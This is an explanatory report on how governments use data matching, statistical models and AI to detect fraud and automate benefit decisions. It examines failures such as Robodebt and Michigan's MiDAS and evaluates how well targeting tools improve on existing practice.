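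The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *USA v. Baylor Scott & White Health* (2020). Medicare had changed its payment rules in 2007 and had encouraged hospitals to document such conditions more thoroughly. The court concluded that the statistics were just as consistent with Baylor having adapted to the rules earlier than other hospitals. Those hospitals' rates had risen every year and by 2017 were within a few percentage points of Baylor's.

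The decision has limited value as a precedent. It concerned whether the complaint was detailed enough to proceed, not whether Baylor's billing was correct. The Fifth Circuit also did not rule out statistical evidence when accompanied by specific details of a fraud.

Still, the other hospitals' rates would also have caught up with Baylor's if they had copied an abusive practice. Peer comparison is weak at detecting fraud that is common among the peers. If 15 of 20 similar clinics bill for hour-long appointments that last 30 minutes, the five honest clinics will be the outliers. Agencies can partly avoid this problem by comparing bills with something outside the peer group, such as the number of hours in a day or a sample of medical records.

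A provider whose billing is an outlier can face consequences well before a court considers any explanation. Pat Naples, a lawyer quoted by Physicians Practice, says that since 2011 federal rules have allowed a "credible allegation of fraud" to be based on data mining of claims, and such an allegation is enough for Medicare to suspend payments. The provider can send a written rebuttal, but the agency can choose whether to consider it. In June 2026 the agency suspended payments to 1,079 providers alongside a national crackdown on health care fraud, though Physicians Practice does not report how many of those cases began with an outlier.

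### Searching for linked claimants

Some fraudulent claims look ordinary when reviewed individually. Suppose an agency receives five plausible applications for $8,000 grants, each under a different name. Three list the same bank account, and each of the other two shares a phone number with one of those three. A check of each application might find nothing wrong, but together they look like the work of one person.

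Network analysis can find such groups. Analysts treat each person, firm or account as a point and draw a line between any two that share a detail. A computer then searches for clusters that are unusually large or tightly connected. These clusters, too, can have innocent explanations, because families share bank accounts, tenants share addresses and one accountant may file applications for hundreds of clients. Analysts therefore have to decide which links are meaningful.

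The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a federal body that oversees pandemic relief and some other spending, does this kind of work across programs. Its executive director, Ken Dieffenbach, said in a PRAC statement (2026) that it looks for patterns, anomalies and connections that indicate possible fraud. PRAC has also given other watchdogs reusable code that searches several data sources at once, according to its *Using Data Intelligence to Fight Pandemic Fraud*.

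PRAC's *Advanced Data Analytics* lists more than 60 data sources with over a billion records. By January 2026 the committee had supported more than 1,200 investigations involving over 24,000 subjects. That averages about 20 subjects per investigation, which suggests that many investigations involved groups rather than lone claimants, though it doesn't show whether network analysis found those groups.

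PRAC has since trained an AI system on millions of pandemic payments to prevent fraud, according to Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (2026). Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, said that AI tools were showing promise in flagging fraud but had already produced unintended results when agencies deployed them quickly without careful design.

### The National Fraud Detection Center

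On August 24, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced the National Fraud Detection Center, a prosecutor-led team that investigates fraud against federal programs. The center is meant to catch people who defraud several programs at once, whom any single agency might miss. SBA OIG's *Department of Justice Announces Launch of National Fraud Detection Center* lists 18 founding members, including the FBI, PRAC, the Treasury Department and the watchdogs of many other agencies. Officials from seven states are also helping.

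The Social Security Administration's inspector general has signed the center's charter and committed analysts and investigators, who will combine their own intelligence with investigative data from other agencies (SSA OIG, 2026).

Much less is public about how the center chooses its suspects. In its announcement, the department mentioned shared technology and analytical capabilities but did not identify a model, a dataset or an error rate, or explain what makes a case suspicious. McDonald, who heads the division that runs the center, promised "cutting-edge data analysis" against health care fraud in a memo, *The Fraud Division's Enforcement Priorities* (2026), but did not describe any methods. Physicians Practice connects the center with peer comparison of billing, but its sources for this are outside advisers, not anything the department has published about the center. As of December 2,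 the center had published no results, according to *The Fraud Division Arrived Before Its Budget Did* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

Error rates matter especially for a center that looks across programs, because more searches mean more chances to flag an honest person. If ten independent checks each flagged 1% of honest people, almost 10% of honest people would be flagged at least once. The center could reduce this problem by requiring several warning signs before it opened a case, but the department has not said whether it does.

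The Department of Justice expects outsiders to explain their methods. Private data miners analyze public data and then sue under the False Claims Act. They have filed more than 45% of whistleblower complaints since fiscal 2024, according to department figures cited in *DOJ Launches National Fraud Detection Center* (Maxman and St. Julien, 2026). In April 2026 the department invited them to present their work. Those who accept should be ready to explain how they validate their findings and why their signals reliably correlate with fraud, according to the department's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*. DeLong, Hontos and colleagues (2026), in *Is There FCA Risk in Your Public Data?*, think the department wants both to use these lawsuits and to discourage weak ones.

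Companies have to prepare for the center without knowing what it will treat as suspicious. Maxman and St. Julien advise them to look for outliers in their own data and document the legitimate business reasons for anything unusual.

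## Automating benefit calculations and office work

When an agency calculates benefits or debts by computer, one mistaken rule can produce thousands of wrong decisions before anyone examines a case.

### Matching records that cover different periods

Data matching works only if the agency links the right records, usually by tax number or by name and date of birth, and those records cover the same period. If the agency links the wrong records, it can attribute a stranger's wages to someone. Comparing records from different periods is a harder mistake to notice, because both records may be correct.

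The IRS's matching program largely avoids mismatched periods because tax returns and employers' reports both cover a full year. Matching is harder for welfare agencies because benefits often depend on what someone earned in a particular week or fortnight, while wage records may show only a quarterly or annual total. An annual total of A$26,000 could mean that a person earned A$1,000 every fortnight or the whole amount in three months.

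### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services tried to work backward from annual totals anyway, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the process had five steps:

1. The department took a person's employment income for the year from tax office records.
2. It divided that income equally among the fortnights of the year.
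3. It compared each equal share with the earnings the person had reported for that fortnight.
4. If the share was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not underreported.
5. If the person failed to do so, it demanded repayment of the benefits it attributed to the missing income.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a tax year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights while earning nothing.

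| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Claimed benefits? | No | Yes |
| Earnings assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared earnings while on benefits | None | A$1,000 per fortnight |

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. To see how large the false debt would be, take the late 2017 rules for Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, as listed in YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September*. A single adult without children received A$538.80 a fortnight. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above A$254. An income of A$1,000 would therefore have reduced it by

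0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = A$522.60.

Over 13 fortnights, averaging would produce a debt of A$6,793.80. The person had correctly received A$7,004.40, so the department would ask for 97% of it back.

Averaging works only for people whose earnings hardly change, and very few recipients had such steady earnings. An analysis for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, summarized in Austaxpolicy, used government data on benefit recipients from 2010–11 to 2018–19. Among recipients who had any income, less than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5% of those on Newstart and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 90% of people whose income varied had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$100 a fortnight.

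A mismatch could still justify asking a recipient about their earnings. Some people who received a notice supplied their real earnings, and the department calculated a debt from those. The 2026 settlement does not compensate this group, because their debts were not based on averaging. Robodebt was so damaging because, for everyone else, the department treated a failure to disprove the average as proof of a debt. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* describes this as shifting the onus of proof from Centrelink, the government's benefits service, onto recipients. The reviews went back as far as 2010–11, so some people would have needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

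In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned officials that averaging might be illegal because the law required actual fortnightly earnings. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and wrongly stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. This account comes from the royal commission's findings, quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

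Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the department kept using it on other people. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled that investigation. It also found that another official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. The commission classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but said there was not enough admissible evidence to prosecute. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

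The government ended the practice soon after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful. By then it had wrongly asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from tax refunds and bank accounts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

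The government canceled the debts, repaid what it had wrongly recovered and agreed in 2021 to pay about A$112 million more. On June 23, 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The new claim alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Because the parties settled, the court did not have to decide the claim, but the judge thought the case had become stronger for the period from 2017 onward.

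People from whom the government recovered money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750. Those who never repaid anything, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they paid, can get A$1,000 if they show the false debt caused them a loss. Anyone eligible for a fixed payment can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more but requires evidence. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028. Some people will therefore be paid more than eight years after the scheme ended.

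### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Averaging led to debts in Australia and to accusations of fraud in Michigan. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 at a cost of $47 million, and laid off a third of its staff, including almost the entire fraud investigation unit. This account comes from *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article that draws partly on an appeals court's summary of claimants' allegations.

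MiDAS spread a worker's earnings for each quarter evenly over the weeks of that quarter. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings for nine weeks. The average is $400 a week, so the worker seems to have hidden $400 in each of those nine weeks.

The agency then posted questions to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It was checking claims up to six years old, so many people no longer used their accounts. The agency did not call, write or email to tell them to log in. If someone did not respond, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS automatically recorded fraud. Fraud requires intent, but the process did not include a check on whether a mistake was deliberate.

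The agency demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the benefits, and it seized tax refunds and wages. People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline. The agency left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered. More than a thousand of the accused went bankrupt, according to Gilman.

The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a partial first review of the 53,633 cases that the system identified as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state checked 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The completed review covered more cases and found a lower rate. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings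 that the computer had made alone. Another 22,589 cases had involved staff. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 findings in all, or 70%, which implies that it reversed roughly 44% of those involving staff.

| Review | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial review, decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
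| Completed review, decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Completed review, with staff involved | 22,589 | About 44% |

The reviewers asked first whether the agency had overpaid someone and then whether the person had tried to commit fraud. A reversed case could therefore still include an honest overpayment, so the rates of 85% and 93% do not measure how many people had received the right amount. The completed review also left out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved by appealing.

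The 44% matters because a common remedy for automated mistakes is to involve a person. Michigan's figures suggest that this helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But it clearly was not enough, and staff who started from the same misleading average often reached the same wrong answer. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, about halfway through the cases with staff involvement, the agency had reversed 47.5% of them, and averaged wages had played a part in 72% of those reversals.

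Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015. In 2017 it announced refunds of $20.8 million, and it dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement of a class action, *Bauserman*, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr notes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) that the settlement covers about 3,000 people. In another case, two of the system's contractors paid a combined $180,000. A later $55 million settlement, sometimes confused with these, covers people whom Michigan asked to repay pandemic-era benefits, according to LegalReader's *Michigan Settles Pandemic-Era Unemployment Lawsuit* (2025).

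### Do such systems criminalize welfare?

Gilman argues that MiDAS, Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit affair all came from a "fraud-first presumption", in which agencies treat poor people who make mistakes as if they were cheating, rather than from isolated technical failures. Before the pandemic, she says, most of what governments called welfare fraud was either honest error under complicated rules or theft by insiders such as caseworkers. With automation, an agency that once needed an investigator for each accusation could make tens of thousands, while each accused person still had to assemble a defense alone.

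Gilman also thinks existing law offers too little protection. A hearing can correct one person's case, but it does little about a faulty rule that applies to everyone, and it may come years after the agency has taken the money. Meanwhile, a person with a fraud record can lose a job or a home. She wants agencies to start by assuming that claimants need support. Among other changes, they would stop calling mistakes "fraud", simplify applications, test their systems before using them and keep humans in charge of decisions.

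The most serious objection is that large-scale fraud is real. Gilman's own article cites a GAO estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total. Criminal groups used stolen identities and automated applications to claim in several states at once, which also harmed the people whose identities they used. Human investigators could not have checked that many claims one by one, and an agency that trusted every applicant would have lost even more.

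Gilman accepts that agencies need to fight this kind of fraud, but points out that organized criminals commit most of it. A system like MiDAS is a poor defense against them. Wage matching might detect a claim in the name of someone who still has a job, but if the agency then fined the named claimant, it would punish the victim of the identity theft. Checking identities and looking for shared bank accounts before payment is more useful against organized theft and demands less of honest claimants.

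Robodebt's arithmetic would have been just as wrong if done by hand, which is one objection to blaming the algorithms, but automation made the calculation fast and cheap enough for the department to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people. The word "criminalize" also fits Michigan, where the agency recorded fraud and prosecutors brought charges, better than Robodebt, which mostly dealt in civil debts. Gilman's case is strongest on the burden of proof. An agency can search hard for fraud and still have to prove it, so the size of the losses does not justify treating silence as guilt.

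### Tools that sort, code and check

Much of the automation in government offices does not involve accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, uses a model to find urgent messages from people who receive Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Claimants write to their case managers through an online journal, and some messages suggest that the writer may come to harm. Specialist staff used to flag these by hand, which took more than 24 hours. The model now checks about two million messages a month, according to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*.

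It is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning. The software searches each message for words and phrases that the model has learned to associate with urgency. The standard formula is

probability of urgency = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b* + Σ*wᵢxᵢ*)),

where *xᵢ* is 1 if phrase *i* appears and 0 if it does not, *wᵢ* is the weight of that phrase, and *b* sets the score for a message with none of them. Suppose *b* is −5, "evicted" has a weight of 2 and "tonight" has a weight of 1.5. A message with neither word gets a probability of 0.7%. "Evicted" alone raises it to 4.7%, and both words together raise it to 18%. If the probability exceeds a cut-off, the message appears in red on the case manager's screen.

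In 2024 the model had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7%. If 1% of messages were urgent, it would flag about 104,000 a month, of which only 16,000 would be urgent, and miss 4,000 urgent ones. The true recall may be lower than DWP's figure. When staff labeled the training messages, they flagged only those that contained certain keywords, so an urgent message in unusual wording may count as non-urgent in the data.

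The precision of DWP's message flags is almost identical to that of MiDAS, where about 15% of the computer's fraud findings survived the completed review. But DWP's false positives do little harm. A case manager who opens a wrongly flagged message can see the mistake at once and remove the flag in perhaps a minute, and the claimant loses nothing and doesn't have to prove anything. In Michigan, a MiDAS mistake could cost someone their benefits and thousands of dollars in penalties, often without their knowledge, and the agency took years to correct it.

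Missing an urgent message is a more dangerous error for DWP's model than flagging one that is not urgent. Case managers still read every message, but they may reply to a missed one too late to prevent harm. This is a good reason to tolerate many false flags, unless staff begin to treat messages without a red flag as safe to leave. DWP has not published figures on how response times for those messages have changed.

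The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has automated a task with even lower stakes for individuals. Its survey of employers about workplace injuries collects hundreds of thousands of written descriptions, such as "slipped on ice and sprained ankle". Staff used to assign each one standard codes for the injury, the body part, the event and its cause. The bureau began to automate this with its 2014 survey, starting with the codes its model assigned with the highest confidence and leaving the rest to people. Computers now assign most of the codes.

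Alexander Measure, who developed the system at the bureau, compared it with human coders on a sample of cases that experts had carefully recoded. He estimated in 2017 that a neural network made 39% fewer errors. This is stronger evidence than agreement with staff, who can be wrong too. A miscoded ankle injury does not affect the worker's pay or legal rights, and the bureau can correct it later. The main danger is a consistent error, such as filing a new kind of accident under an old heading, because it could hide a trend. Regular recoding by experts would reveal such errors.

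The Social Security Administration's tools are closer to decisions that matter to individuals. Its Insight software, which Engstrom and colleagues studied, checks draft decisions on disability claims for about 30 kinds of possible error. For example, a draft might say that a claimant can do only sedentary work but deny benefits because the claimant could take a job that involves heavy lifting. Insight flags the conflict, and a judge or staff member decides whether to change the draft.

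Such a warning is easy to check because both passages are in the same document, and it comes before the claimant has lost anything. But software that checks a draft for contradictions can't detect whether the judge believed the wrong doctor. To find out whether Insight improves decisions, the agency would need to do more than count warnings. It would need to compare how often appeals succeed in similar cases with and without the software.

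### Time saved by generative assistants

Government trials of generative assistants usually emphasize how much time employees say they saved. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that participants in a UK trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 civil servants estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. In a Pennsylvania trial of ChatGPT, also reported in 2025, state employees estimated they saved 95 minutes on the days they used it. In early 2026, DWP estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day, based on surveys of staff with and without the tool.

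People are not good at estimating how long a task would have taken without help, and those who like a new tool may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The estimates can also leave out work that moves to someone else. If a caseworker drafts a letter 20 minutes faster but a supervisor spends 15 more minutes correcting it, the office has saved only five minutes.

In an evaluation published in August 2025, the UK's Department for Business and Trade asked staff about Copilot and also watched some of them carry out tasks. Those with Copilot summarized reports and wrote emails somewhat faster and better than those without it. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analyzed data in Excel more slowly and less well. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

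The observed tasks involved few people, and newer models may well do better at spreadsheets. But the evaluation shows why multiplying the 26 minutes by the number of civil servants doesn't give the gain for taxpayers. A benefits office would learn more by counting the claims it finishes correctly each week, including any it has to reopen. The risk also depends on who reads the draft. An official who knows a case can easily correct a bad summary, but a claimant who receives a confidently worded letter with the wrong deadline may have no reason to doubt it.

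### When applicants use AI too

The public can use the same AI tools, and some offices are struggling with the resulting requests. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that seriously strains a service. Its definition of an AI agent includes even ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

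Researchers looked in 12 countries for services where AI may have contributed to a surge in demand, and found 84 cases across 11 of them. They used language models to search for evidence and had a person check each case. To count, a surge needed a plausible way for AI to have contributed, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or another credible source who attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one in twenty of the 2,288 services considered met all three conditions.

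In 87% of the cases, people used AI to produce legally sophisticated text cheaply and then handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people used AI to make false medical certificates for disability benefits, though most people in the dataset seem to have acted in good faith.

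Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused these surges. Demand for public services also changes with the economy and policy, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Officials may blame AI too readily, especially when long, polished letters are easy to notice. But the method also misses any surge that nobody has publicly linked to AI. Government bodies themselves made the link in 58 of the 84 cases, so flooding is probably real in at least some services, but the dataset can't show how common it is.

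Flooding reverses the imbalance behind Robodebt, in which the department could issue a demand with almost no effort and the recipient had to do the work of answering it. Now a claimant can produce a long submission in minutes, and an official may have a legal duty to read and answer it. The same tools could help the many people who fail to claim benefits they are entitled to because the forms are too difficult, as well as people challenging a wrongful debt. More applications may partly reflect needs that the agency had overlooked.

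Governments had responded in just over half of the cases. They introduced AI tools of their own in 21, redesigned part of the service in 13, and made it harder to apply in 14. Australia, for instance, has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect fees, limits and in-person appointments to work, and governments can introduce them quickly. But such barriers put off poor and vulnerable people most, and someone who can afford a fee can still send a 4,000-page letter. The researchers would prefer agencies to prepare before a surge by identifying the most exposed services and adding digital identity checks to them. An agency could then limit the number of claims per person without charging a fee, and fill in the details it already holds.

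## Measured gains over existing practice

A tool benefits an agency only to the extent that it improves on the results the agency would have had without it. In the earlier example of 5,000 reviews, a tool found 300 wrongful claims and random selection found 100, but few agencies choose cases at random. If experienced staff or a simple rule would have found 280, the tool has added only 20.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the tool. Official savings claims usually rely on an assumed counterfactual, while backtests use a simulated one and field experiments use a measured one.

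### The Treasury's recovery figures

The US Treasury makes about 1.4 billion payments a year, worth $6.9 trillion (Gizmodo). It began using AI to detect check fraud in fiscal 2023 and later announced that it had recovered over $375 million that year as a result (*Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*). For fiscal 2024, it claimed to have prevented or recovered over $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments, up from $652.7 million the year before (GovExec, 2024).

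Some news reports credit AI with the whole $4 billion. CDO Magazine does so, but its own breakdown mentions machine learning only for checks.

| Activity in fiscal 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Identifying and prioritizing high-risk transactions | $2.5 billion prevented |
| Identifying check fraud faster with machine learning | $1 billion recovered |
| Expanding risk-based screening | $500 million prevented |
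| Making the payment schedule more efficient | $180 million prevented |

Machine learning may also have contributed to the first line, since Gizmodo reports that the Treasury used it to prioritize high-risk transactions. A more efficient payment schedule has no obvious connection to AI.

Even the $1 billion is not a measured gain, because crediting the tool with all of it assumes that the Treasury would otherwise have recovered nothing. The Treasury described the new process as a way to strengthen and speed up recoveries from banks, which implies that some recoveries were already happening.

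Subtracting the previous year's recoveries doesn't isolate the tool's contribution, because the amount of fraud was also changing. Financial institutions filed over 350,000 reports of possible check fraud in 2021 and over 680,000 in 2022. Suppose check fraud rises from $500 million to $1 billion in a year, and the old process recovers 20% of it each year. Recoveries would rise from $100 million to $200 million without a new tool. If a new tool brings them to $300 million, an agency could announce $300 million "recovered with AI" or an increase of $200 million, but the tool has added $100 million.

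The 2023 figures are also hard to reconcile. GovExec reports that the $652.7 million total included $346.2 million in recovered improper payments, which is less than the $375 million the Treasury credited to its AI process alone. The two figures may be based on different definitions. Both are gross amounts that exclude the cost of software and investigators and the harm to people whose legitimate payments the Treasury delayed.

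*Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026) reports the Treasury's latest results from data matching. In fiscal 2026 the Treasury screened more than 1.1 billion payments, worth about $3.7 trillion, and returned about 13,500 that would have gone to dead people. The returned payments were worth $175 million, or about $13,000 each, and that total is closer to a gain than the amount screened.

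Altus (2026) reported in *Treasury intercepts nearly $99M in federal payments to deceased individuals* that the July total was only about 4,900 returned payments out of 885 million screened. Nearly two thirds of the year's returned payments therefore came from roughly the last fifth screened. New data or a delay in counting could explain the jump as easily as a better method could.

The counterfactual is more believable here, because many of these payments would probably have gone out otherwise. But the government can already reclaim some payments made after a death from the recipient's bank, so it might have recovered part of the $175 million anyway.

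Access to Do Not Pay, the Treasury's service for checking payments against other databases, went from about 4% of federal programs to 99% within a year. This was a good opportunity to measure the gain, because the Treasury could have connected programs in random order and compared improper payments in those that joined early with improper payments in those still waiting. Even when an agency estimates the savings generously, they may be modest, as with a UK model that screens requests for advances on benefits.

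### Choosing past inspections again

A backtest of how an agency chooses its cases has an obvious difficulty, because researchers know the outcomes only for cases someone checked.

Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, found a partial way around this problem. The Italian tax agency audits only about 2% of sole traders' returns, but it has five years to audit each one. It may therefore later audit a return it passed over this year, which reveals what an earlier audit would have found.

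The researchers had about 19 million tax returns for 2007 to 2012 and the results of 257,701 audits. They trained a random forest to predict how much evasion each audit would uncover, then removed the least promising tenth of the audits and tried two kinds of replacement.

| Change to the audit program | Evasion detected | Evasion repaid on time |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the least promising 10% of audits | −3.1% | −2.8% |
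| Replace them with audits of average yield | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| Replace them with the most promising returns audited later | Up to +39% | +29% |

The second row is easier to believe. An average tenth of the audits should find about 10% of the evasion, and the worst tenth found only about 3%, so replacing the worst tenth with an average one should add roughly 7%. The 39% depends on which returns officials later chose to audit, since all the replacements came from that group. Officials might have held back unusually promising cases. Battaglini and colleagues think this unlikely, because a delay risks losing the money altogether, and they found that late audits had broadly similar results to other audits. In both versions of the swap, officials still chose 90% of the audits.

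In one of the best-known American backtests, *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) predicted which facilities would fail inspections under the Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution. They estimated that sending inspectors to the riskiest facilities could detect more than seven times as many violations as existing practice. When they gave every facility some chance of an inspection and kept each state within its own inspection budget, the estimate fell to about twice as many. Most of the sevenfold improvement therefore depended on ignoring limits that real agencies face. According to Karanicolas, the Environmental Protection Agency was experimenting with automated inspection targeting by 2024.

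Chicago's health department tested a model on about two months of restaurant inspections in the fall of 2014. Inspectors kept to their usual schedule, and analysts then calculated what would have happened if the inspectors had visited the same restaurants in order of predicted risk. The inspectors would have found critical violations, the most serious kind, about a week earlier on average, and would have found 69% of them in the first half of the test instead of 55%. The total would not have changed, because the restaurants were the same.

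A later reanalysis casts doubt on part of that gain. In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2022) found that the model treated inspections unequally depending on who carried them out, and that some parts of the city benefited more than others as a result. The model used information about the inspector as well as the restaurant. If a strict inspector recorded critical violations on 30% of visits and a lenient one on 5%, a model with this information would put the strict inspector's visits first, and violations would be recorded sooner even if all the restaurants were equally clean.

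*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used much better data on workplace safety. In an earlier inspection program, OSHA had chosen some of the workplaces at random, so the researchers could compare later injuries at inspected and uninspected workplaces. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

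They then used machine learning to estimate what other targeting rules would have achieved. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had inspected the workplaces where a visit would help most. It could have prevented nearly as many by inspecting the workplaces where the model predicted the most injuries. The researchers valued either change at up to $850 million over a decade. This is the most persuasive of the American results, partly because it measures injuries prevented rather than violations recorded. But the improvement from retargeting is simulated, and the estimate assumes that inspectors would have gone to the workplaces the model selected and done the same work there.

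### Inspectors against a formula in Senegal

Researchers tested that assumption in Senegal, where inspectors had always chosen which firms to audit. From 2018, the tax administration used a formula to select about half of the audit program in the participating offices, and inspectors chose most of the rest.

In the formula described in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), a firm's score rose if it had declared less revenue than customs records, government contracts or its trading partners' filings implied. It also rose if the firm looked unusual next to others of similar size in the same industry, such as by having a very low profit margin. Mismatches counted for more than unusual figures, which might only mean that a firm was badly run or had had a bad year. The researchers chose a simple formula over machine learning because they wanted inspectors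 to understand it and had few digitized audit results to train a model on. An early random forest had predicted past evasion about as well as the formula.

In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) found that the inspectors chose audits better than the formula did. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the formula had chosen, and those audits detected 47% less evasion. The formula's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. A 2026 release of the study's code gives the same figures, but another version of the abstract gives gaps of 18 points and 89%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

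It had also changed as the data improved. In 2022, working from partial audit records, the researchers had found similar rates of evasion under both methods. Their early analysis is still useful for understanding what may have gone wrong:

- Inspectors could see which cases came from the "new methods". Senior officials urged them to follow the assigned order, but inspectors' pay and career incentives did not change, so they could put more effort into cases they had picked themselves.
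- Inspectors chose larger firms. At the same rate of evasion, a larger firm owes more money, while the formula treated low declared revenue as a warning sign.
- Records from third parties covered only about 28% of taxpayers. Where these existed, the formula was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion, and where they did not, it was less likely to.

The first explanation makes it hard to say how much of the shortfall came from bad choices and how much from half-hearted audits. But the researchers also estimated that a machine learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They think the results reflect the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

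Giving inspectors more information had a different effect from choosing firms for them. For some randomly selected desk audits, which inspectors carry out from their offices, the researchers gave inspectors the combined data on the firm or a list of its main risks. In the early results, these inspectors were more likely to start the audit but did not find more evasion.

### Accurate flags that changed little in India

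The formula in Senegal may have chosen badly. In India, researchers tested a model that chose well and still made little measurable difference.

Their target was the "bogus firm", which exists only on paper and sells fake receipts. Under a value-added tax, a business owes tax on its sales minus the tax it has already paid on its purchases. Suppose the rate is 10% and a shop has sales of 1 million rupees and purchases of 500,000. It owes 50,000 rupees. If it buys fake receipts for another 400,000 rupees of purchases, its bill falls to 10,000. Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2018) cite media reports that estimate the annual loss from such firms at about $300 million in Delhi alone.

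The work began as a backtest on tax returns from Delhi, described in *Who's bogus?* (2018). Battaglini and colleagues note that only 538 of the about 300,000 firms in the data were known to be fraudulent. Any of the others might have been fraudulent too, and Medicare has the same problem with its past claims.

*Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports a later field trial in an Indian state. The researchers trained a model on several years of tax returns, and officials inspected firms it flagged. For comparison, the researchers withheld a randomly selected group of firms from inspection. The model was accurate both in simulation and when inspectors went to look for the firms. But the inspections did not significantly increase the number of fraudulent registrations canceled or the amount of tax recovered.

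Both findings can be true. Suppose inspectors visit 100 flagged firms, find that 80 do not exist and cancel 60 registrations. If officials also cancel 55 registrations among 100 similar flagged firms that the trial kept off the inspection list, the new inspections have added only five cancellations. Without the comparison group, an agency would probably have reported all 60.

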